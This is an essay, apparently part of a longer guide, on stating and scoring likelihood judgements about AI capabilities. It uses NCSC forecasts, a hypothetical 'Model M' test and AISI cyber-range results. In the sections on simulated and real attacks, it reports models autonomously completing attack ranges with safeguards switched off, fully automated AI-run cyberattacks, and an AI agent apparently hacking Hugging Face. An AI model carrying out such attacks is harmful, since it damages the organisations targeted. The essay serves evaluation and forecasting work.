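Many people will know the tester's statement about Model M only from a summary, a headline or a colleague's message. Anyone who shortens the statement can accidentally change the likelihood it expresses, as several people did with a British judgement about AI in June 2026.

### From "highly likely" to "will"

Richard Horne heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks. On 17 June he gave the annual security lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure. In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*,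 an assessment of the period to 2028, the NCSC describes its assessors as part of the PHIA's organisation, so its terms should follow the British yardstick.

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (RUSI, 2026), the host's own summary, has "likely" instead. *Hostile states linked to 75% of cyber attacks affecting UK's critical systems* (Sims, 2026) has almost the same sentence, so both may have copied a press text that had already softened the term. In *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (Computer Weekly, 2026), the line under the headline has hackers "will" do it, but the article itself has "will likely". A story on Newswav, a news republishing site, also has "will" without a qualifier.

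| Wording | Who used it | Range on the British yardstick | Chance left that it won't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | Horne, as ITPro quoted him | About 80–90% | About 10–20% |
| Likely | RUSI, Sims, and Computer Weekly in the article | About 55–75% | About 25–45% |
| Will | Computer Weekly under the headline, and Newswav | None | None |

At the midpoint of each range, the change to "likely" raised the implied chance of the attacks not happening from 15% to 35%. The change to "will" removed that chance.

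RUSI's sentence also differs from Horne's in referring to attackers exploiting the weaknesses "at scale". Large-scale exploitation can't be more probable than exploitation at any scale, so the NCSC could consistently call the first "likely" and the second "highly likely". A reader of the summary can't tell whether somebody made that judgement or just shortened "highly likely" to "likely".

Some journalists kept the term. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) both put "highly likely" in quotation marks and attributed it to an NCSC assessment. Horne's sentence did not include a percentage that journalists could quote.

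A percentage might have helped, but a summary can also leave out the conditions attached to a number. Computer Weekly reported in a headline that hostile states had launched 200 attacks in five months. The NCSC had counted just over 200 incidents in the year to May, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. The headline kept the number but changed the period and left out the share. Similarly, a colleague might correctly repeat "11%" for Model M but leave out the limit of $10,000 an attempt.

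The same two edits would do more damage to a negative capability claim. On the American scale, the first would change "very unlikely" to have the capability (5–20%) to "unlikely" (20–45%), and the second would change "unlikely" to "cannot". With a cut-off of 17%, the first edit could persuade the manager to buy safeguards that the evidence doesn't justify. The second would persuade the manager to skip them even if the cut-off were 1%.

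### Six steps

Two published standards cover most of what the tester has to write. ODNI's directive deals with judgements of any kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models, developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its first version applies only to sets of test questions about chemistry and biology, though most of it would suit Model M. Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, not for pointing to another document, which is a good rule for a statement that people will pass around on its own.

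1. **State the claim with its conditions.** STREAM asks for the version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. ODNI asks analysts to address the timing and nature of an outcome as well as its likelihood. Conditions can decide the result. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recounts, OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one right answer. When the test's designers had them pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. "No better than o1" was true only of the easier format.

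2. **Give the likelihood as a term with its numbers beside it.** ODNI supplies the terms and their ranges but doesn't tell analysts to print the ranges in the sentence. The reason to do so comes from the experiments on readers. STREAM doesn't ask for a probability at all. It asks which scores would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, whether the developer chose them before the test, how many times the developer ran the test, and how uncertain the results are. A tester who followed STREAM alone could give the manager everything needed to work out a likelihood, except the likelihood.

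3. **Put confidence in its own sentence, with the reason.** ODNI's ban on combining the two ratings requires the separate sentence, and the British guidance asks for the reason. But somebody who copies only one sentence will leave the confidence rating behind. The tester can reduce the loss by starting the first sentence with "After ten failures with one setup". This describes the evidence without giving a confidence level, so the directive allows it.

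4. **Name the evidence and the assumption that matter most.** ODNI encourages analysts to explain which sources matter most to a judgement. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. For Model M, that assumption is the 70% detection probability. STREAM asks how much each test contributed to the conclusion, and its sample text grades evidence from "primary" to "minor".

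5. **Say what would change the judgement.** ODNI asks for indicators, meaning things that would alter the judgement if somebody detected them. STREAM asks what results would have significantly changed the conclusion, and whether the developer had registered them publicly or with a credible outsider. When reviewers applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found no concrete conditions of this kind in any of them. (All three reports came out before STREAM did.)

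6. **Set a date or an event after which the statement lapses.** Neither standard requires this. STREAM comes closest, by asking how better elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. For a model that anyone can download, it also asks about the next 12 to 24 months. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from the one they published before, without boilerplate. If a second setup fails, the tester's next statement should therefore give the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

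ODNI also wants the main message at the start, which helps readers who may stop there. The first sentence should therefore state both the claim and its likelihood. The statement has to give a date instead of "today", because otherwise forwarding it in February would change what it covers.

### The finished statement

> Based mainly on ten failures with one setup, we estimate that there is about an 11% chance (very unlikely, 5–20%) that anyone could get Model M to reproduce the test paper's results in at least half of attempts, using methods available on 1 December 2026 and at most $10,000 an attempt. We have low confidence in this estimate because we tried only one setup and have not checked how often it succeeds with models known to have the capability. The developer and we chose the test paper in advance to represent the developer's capability threshold. Model M receives the paper's text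 without its code and must match the main results within margins we set before the test. The $10,000 covers everything spent on an attempt, including the full cost of any further training. Before the test, we put the chance that Model M had the capability at 30%, and we assume the test had a 70% chance of revealing the capability if it was there. Our estimate should be 20% if that chance was only 40%, and 4% if it was 90%. Running the same setup on models known to have the capability could move our estimate to about either figure. A setup that succeeded in at least half of a long run of attempts would show that Model M has the capability. This statement lapses after 1 March 2027, or sooner if the developer trains Model M further or anyone reports a setup that works much better on similar tasks. "Very unlikely" has the meaning given in US Intelligence Community Directive 203.

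The first sentence is about 50 words long, so an editor will want to shorten it. The editor could cut the opening phrase, since the next paragraph repeats most of it, but should keep the 11% and the words "anyone could get Model M to". Without those words, a reader could easily think that Model M succeeds in 11% of attempts.

The statement needs an expiry date because the manager has to decide about people who will use the model next spring, with whatever methods they have then. Three months is a judgement based on the shorter end of STREAM's outlook. A manager who knows that better tools are coming in January should choose an earlier date.

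The tester should also write a version for people who have room for only two sentences:

> There is about an 11% chance that anyone could get Model M to reproduce the test paper reliably with the methods available on 1 December 2026. This is a low-confidence estimate based on ten failures with one setup.

It omits the spending limit and the exact success rate, but the tester chose those omissions. That is safer than leaving the choice to someone who doesn't know which conditions matter.

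### Rewriting published sentences

An editor can use the same steps to find what is missing from someone else's published sentence. The editor can reorganise the sentence but shouldn't invent a likelihood for its author. Leaving a blank is more honest and shows the author exactly what to supply.

A sentence that already contains an estimative term needs the least work. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, describes AI as "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". This is a claim about an effect that AI won't have, which is close enough to a missing capability to test the method:

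> AI is unlikely (about 25–35%) to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors by [date]. We have [level] confidence in this judgement because [reason].

On the yardstick, the original sentence leaves roughly a three in ten chance of a fundamental change, though many readers would take it as a reassurance. If the NCSC's analysts thought the chance was much smaller, they should have chosen a term for a lower probability. They also need to explain what counts as a fundamental change, or nobody will be able to check the judgement later.

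A comparison is harder to rewrite. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, the NCSC's annual report judged that hostile actors are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities. That combines two claims:

> There is a [likelihood] chance that hostile actors will use AI to scale up existing techniques by [date].
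>
> There is a [likelihood] chance that they will use AI to find new vulnerabilities by [date].

"More likely" means only that the first number is higher than the second. The second could be 5% or 85%, so the rewrite has to leave both blank. The NCSC was comparing what attackers would mostly do with AI, which can't support the claim that AI is unable to find new vulnerabilities, though a hurried reader might conclude that. The same story reports that, a week earlier, governments and companies were rushing out security updates after people using AI discovered two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of websites.

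Anthropic's September 2026 verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 does concern a missing capability. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of its CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A fuller version would be:

> There is a [likelihood] chance that Claude Mythos 5.1, with any elicitation available in September 2026 at up to [budget], can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. We have [level] confidence in this estimate because [reason]. Evidence against the capability includes the model's lack of novel ideas and its mistakes that only an expert would catch. [Result] would change our judgement. This statement expires on [date].

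Only the evidence comes from Anthropic's own statement. "Some uncertainty" doesn't specify a likelihood, and an editor who chose "unlikely" would be attributing to Anthropic a judgement it hadn't stated. The elicitation and budget are also proposals, since the company may have meant a narrower claim. Anthropic's staff could fill in these blanks in an afternoon if they agreed, and if they didn't, the range of their answers would be worth publishing too.

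### What goes wrong, and what it costs to fix

Authors sometimes drop the estimative term themselves. In November, the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News ran the Associated Press story with "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in the first line. The people who approve a judgement should therefore also approve the headline and the press text. For Model M, a suitable headline would be "Model M: about an 11% chance that it can reproduce the test paper". This takes a little more time, and the headline will probably attract a good deal less attention. An agency that wants companies to replace old equipment may think "facing attacks" is worth the inaccuracy, but it will then have trouble persuading readers that its terms have exact meanings. No approval process can control outside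 editors, so the short version has to be easy to copy.

Problems with confidence ratings tend to be harder to notice, because authors are seldom criticized for writing "moderate". American analysts appear to use it by default. A reviewer can ask the author what evidence would raise the rating by one level and what weakness would lower it. Model M's tester can answer the first question, since successful runs on models known to have the capability would justify "moderate". An author with no answer should delete the rating and keep the description of the evidence. Reviewing every rating this way takes time, and deleting some of them makes statements harder to compare. Authors might also learn to write "low" every time, which would be just as uninformative and would make sound evidence look weak.

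Vague wording protects testers even better, since nobody can show that "we cannot rule out the capability" was wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of error. A developer could enforce this by requiring every statement to give either a likelihood or a reason for omitting one, such as "We give no likelihood because we have no basis for estimating the detection probability". Testers bear most of the risk, because readers may blame them whenever a capability they called improbable turns out to exist. Unless managers judge testers on their whole record, testers will soon go back to writing "cannot rule out".

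The hardest problem is that the developer has a stake in the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and that the drug company Merck hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer could influence the conclusion without doing anything so deliberate. If Model M's developer persuaded the tester to raise the detection probability from 70% to 90%, the likelihood would fall from 11% to 4%, and "very unlikely" would become "almost no chance". The change would be hard to challenge because both detection probabilities are guesses.

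Leaving out a comparison can have a similar effect, whatever the motive. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of its own earlier models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, "better than our last model" and "at least as good as experts" give very different impressions of the same results.

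Model M's tester can guard against this by sending the prior, the detection probability and the passing score to an outside body before running the test. STREAM gives full credit only to developers who state whether they registered their interpretation in advance, and they may change it later if they disclose the change. When a developer must keep details secret for security reasons, STREAM accepts an outsider's confirmation in the report instead. The outside body needs access, expertise and time, which are all scarce just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have given evaluators only days, or even hours, to interpret results, and they ask developers to report how long the evaluators had. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may also hesitate to object. Because STREAM assesses only the reporting, a developer could satisfy every criterion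 and still draw the wrong conclusion from a poor test.

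## Checking the judgements against what happened

A tester can write a clear and complete statement and still be badly calibrated. The only way to find out is to compare past judgements with what happened. That is difficult for AI, because few organisations have publicly used probability terms with defined ranges to judge what AI can't yet do. Britain's NCSC has done so at least twice, and later events make it possible to check both judgements roughly.

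### Two British judgements

The NCSC looked two years ahead in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024. It expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging, mostly by improving attackers' existing methods. It judged that "more advanced uses" were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25 to 35%.

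The assessors assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, which they defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. Their judgement would not have applied if a breakthrough had come and attackers had used it. But if the forecast failed, people could easily disagree about whether there had been a breakthrough. For example, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged in late 2024, and a defender of the forecast could call them a breakthrough even if a critic saw only ordinary progress.

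No public evidence suggests that the forecast was wrong, so on that evidence it didn't need this defence. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, AISI recalls that two years earlier the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. However, a state might secretly have had something better, and the NCSC never defined "more advanced".

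The second judgement has held up less well. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated 7 May 2025, the NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027". It added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". "Unlikely" leaves roughly a three in ten chance of such attacks, but the statement about skilled attackers has no estimative term and seems to rule them out.

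The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75% chance on the yardstick. This was a fair warning about a fast-moving subject, but nobody can score it, because the assessors didn't say what would count as a surprise.

Neither assessment gives confidence ratings for its judgements. Ratings would have been useful in 2025, because even the best available judgement about such a volatile subject could deserve low confidence. Tech Monitor quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second assessment, as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", so the original may contain ratings or definitions that the public text lacks.

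### Simulated attacks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

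Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 is, by itself, weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes in their twenty combined attempts about 18% of the time.

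A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who had written "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" without naming the version would soon have been wrong. The statement about Model M avoids this problem because it lapses if the developer trains the model further.

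These results do not show that the event the NCSC judged unlikely has happened. The ranges had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start, so the attacks were not end-to-end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

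A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and again nobody was defending the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

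### Reported real attacks

Several organisations reported fully automated attacks on real targets in 2026. In July, the security firm Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI agent (The News International, *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*, 2026). An Israeli firm claimed another first, which Tom's Hardware describes as an attack on Taiwan's government. In September, *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent had reached a Spanish company's data and that an investigation was still under way.

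The most detailed claim came from Google on 16 November. Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the break-in (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The evidence suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave obvious traces.

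At most one of these attacks can have been the first. Google's analysts may have doubted the earlier reports, not known about them, or meant something narrower by "fully automated". The claim that no person intervened is also a negative claim, which investigators have to infer from what the attackers left behind, and a person who gave one or two instructions might leave no trace. Security firms also have some interest in announcing a first.

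Otto also mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in the summer, apparently without aiming at specific targets. The NCSC was writing about criminals and hostile states, so it isn't clear whether a hack by an agent with no attacker behind it would count.

A lack of such reports would have been only weak evidence that the attacks weren't happening. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

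Fully automated attacks also remain a small part of the problem. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used familiar methods. In November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the maker knew of them, up from 11 per month earlier in the year, but that count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

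### Has the unlikely event happened?

The answer depends on what the NCSC's words meant, and the published assessment defines none of the ones that matter.

| Words in the judgement | A reading that the reported attacks meet | A reading that they may not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Somebody has built a working system. | Attackers can rely on such systems. |
| Fully automated | Nobody intervenes once the attack begins. | Nobody sets up the system or picks the targets either. |
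| End-to-end | It runs from the break-in to stolen or destroyed data. | It runs from choosing a target to profiting from the result. |
| Advanced | An unskilled attacker could not do it alone. | It can get past a well-defended organisation unnoticed. |

If Google is right, a fully automated, end-to-end attack has happened in the ordinary sense of those words. But a noisy attack on websites is far from what most security experts would call advanced, and nobody has publicly shown an automated attack on a well-defended organisation. The judgement as a whole has therefore probably held so far, but only because it is limited to "advanced" attacks, a term left undefined. The sentence about skilled attackers remaining in the loop has held up less well, since Google reports an attack with nobody in the loop. A defender of the NCSC could reply that skilled people must have built the system.

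The deadline is just as unclear. "To 2027" could mean until 2027 begins, less than a month from now, or until the end of that year. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* paraphrases the judgement as "unlikely before 2027", which assumes the earlier date. An automated attack on a bank in June 2027 would fall within the forecast period only if that period runs to the end of the year. The phrase "by 2028" in Richard Horne's June lecture is ambiguous in the same way.

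An attack that met every definition before the deadline would not refute "unlikely". Events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, and a forecaster whose "unlikely" events never happened would be using the wrong word. The attack would be only moderate evidence against the NCSC's judgement. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance at 80%, and a minister had trusted the two equally beforehand. The attack was 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as probable on the rival's estimate as on the NCSC's, so the minister should now think it about 73% likely that the rival had the better estimate.

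The NCSC's more recent wording will be even harder to check. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks, as quoted by KBY Technologies. "Possible" isn't on the yardstick, "perhaps" weakens "likely", which is, and "a proportion" could mean 1% or 60%. A blog post doesn't have to meet the standards of a formal assessment, but it may well have more readers. The NCSC also advised organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, which would include its own assessment of May 2025.

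### Scoring many judgements

A calibration table groups a forecaster's judgements by their stated likelihood and gives the share of each group that came true, which shows whether the likelihoods match events. The table below is for an invented tester who made 100 claims that various models had certain capabilities. Each claim was later shown to be true or false.

| Stated likelihood | Claims | Came true | Share that came true | Average Brier score |
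|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.19 |

The tester looks well calibrated at 10% and nearly so at 70%, but 9 of the 20 claims at 30% came true, rather than the expected 6. Luck could easily explain this. If 20 independent claims each have a 30% chance, 9 or more will come true about 11% of the time. With the same share of 40 claims, 18 or more would come true by luck only about 3% of the time. Twenty claims with the same term are too few to show anything but a gross error, and the NCSC's two are far too few.

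The Brier score, on which lower is better, measures more than calibration. Averaged over all 100 claims, the tester's score is 0.146. Another tester could have noticed that 30 of the 100 claims came true overall and given every claim 30%. That tester would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21, which is worse, and would be no help to a manager who wants to know which models need safeguards. The difference comes from discrimination, which means giving higher likelihoods to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. The average score splits into these parts:

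> 0.146 = 0.210 (how unpredictable the claims were) + 0.005 (calibration error) − 0.069 (discrimination)

The first part depends on the claims, not the tester. A tester who judges only whether tiny old models can do advanced research will get an excellent score without any skill, so two testers' scores are comparable only if they judged the same claims or claims of similar difficulty.

Intelligence agencies could have scored themselves this way for decades, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are. Canada is the main exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that one Canadian unit produced over about six years. Policy Options gives an example: analysts called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that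 either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. That forecast has a number, a defined event and a deadline, so anyone can score it later.

Both calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and both groups did better on easier questions. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used verbal terms that the researchers could turn into numbers. These were also well calibrated but somewhat underconfident, meaning that the analysts' likelihoods were closer to 50% than the results justified. The researchers found no evidence that the forecasts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

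This is the best evidence that professionals can use verbal scales accurately. However, 1,609 forecasts in the second study (44%) had no term that the researchers could score, so the results describe only the analysts' clearer judgements. The subject also matters, because countries at peace usually stay at peace for another six months, which makes them easier to forecast, while a forecaster who expects AI models to stay the same will often be wrong.

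### Why "cannot" is hard to score

One working setup can refute a claim that a model lacks a capability, but no number of failed attempts can prove the claim. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished the test The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate, ten failures in a row would be unsurprising, so a second laboratory could easily have run the same test and reported that Kimi K3 could not finish it.

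Unsettled cases distort any record of such claims. Suppose a well-calibrated tester gives each of 100 models an 11% chance of having some capability, and 11 of them have it. Within a year, users find working setups for 6 of the 11. If the scorer counts the other 94 models as lacking the capability, only 6% are recorded as having it, and the tester looks underconfident that models lack it. If the scorer leaves out the 94 unsettled cases, all 6 remaining models have the capability, and the tester's 11% looks far too low.

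The tester can get around this by adding a forecast that is certain to have an answer. For Model M, a second setup with unrelated weaknesses has about an 8% chance of succeeding (the 11% chance that the model has the capability, multiplied by a 70% chance that the setup would reveal it). "There is an 8% chance that our second setup will succeed in January" can be checked against the result by February. The manager cares more about the 11%, but a tester who makes many such forecasts builds a track record, and the 11% rests on the same reasoning.

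Forecasts about all models have a different problem, which is that one new model can overturn many of them at once. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. NIST later counted four that had, besides Kimi K3, and the best finished it in 7 of 10 attempts. Someone who had forecast in March, separately for each leading developer, that it was unlikely to have such a model by the end of the year would have been wrong several times, largely for one reason.

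Suppose the same 20 forecasts at 30% all depend on whether an unusually strong model appears before the deadline, which has a 20% chance of happening. Each forecast has an 80% chance of coming true if the model appears and a 17.5% chance if it doesn't. The weighted average is still 30%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

| Result | If the forecasts are independent | If they depend on the same new model |
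|---|---|---|
| 9 or more of 20 come true | 11% | 20% |
| 16 or more of 20 come true | About 1 in 180,000 | 13% |

In most periods, three or four of the twenty forecasts will come true, and the forecaster will look too pessimistic about safety. Occasionally about sixteen will, and the same forecaster will look incompetent. A reviewer who treats the forecasts as independent would take that result as overwhelming proof of bad judgement, and the readers who tend to blame forecasters after a surprise would presumably agree.

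Claims about a single existing model are less vulnerable to new releases, since nothing another developer releases can change what Model M could do in December 2026. Several of these claims can still be wrong together if the tester used the same weak setup for all of them. For example, a prompt that turned out to work on Model M might well work on ten other models the same tester had judged. A reviewer should therefore count the separate causes of the errors as well as the errors themselves, and look at judgements from several years and subjects before deciding that a tester is overconfident.

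### The record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, even when the forecasters worked closely with the evidence. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed this to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded both trends. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. AISI had warned that its trend line was not a prediction, but readers who needed a prediction had little else to base one on.

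Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had also expected its own test, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The test took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

In November 2026, two forecasting groups sharply brought forward the dates by which they expect advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

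These revisions show that the forecasters now think their earlier forecasts were wrong. The dates haven't arrived, so the new forecasts could still turn out to be the mistaken ones. The two groups were probably reacting to much of the same news, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, a forecaster who uses evidence well should revise upwards about as much as downwards over time. AISI's change and both groups' revisions all went in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters had been reacting too little to signs of fast progress.

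The forecasts that proved too slow were about what models can do by themselves on a computer, so a correction based on them should apply only to claims of that kind, such as the one about Model M. Raising every likelihood by a fixed amount would be a mistake, because the forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices expected far too much of AI, or at least of beginners using it.

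Some forecasts about AI are defined well enough to settle disputes about whether they came true. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already out. The reason is clear from the question's wording, as it would not be with a term like "advanced". Some people will still find the ruling pedantic, since the government had done something very close to what the experts were asked about.

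Model M's tester can set up the same kind of record now, before anyone knows the answer. It should include the 11%, the prior and the detection probability behind it, the forecast of 8% for the second setup, and the date when someone will run that setup. On 1 March 2027, when the statement lapses, the tester should also record whether anyone else has found a working setup and how hard people tried, because a lack of reports means little if nobody looked. One result will show almost nothing about how well calibrated the tester is, but thirty forecasts at 8%, on unrelated capabilities, would begin to. If six or more of those second setups succeeded, which would happen to a well-calibrated tester only about 3% of the time, the manager would have good reason to treat that tester's next "very unlikely" as closer to 20%.
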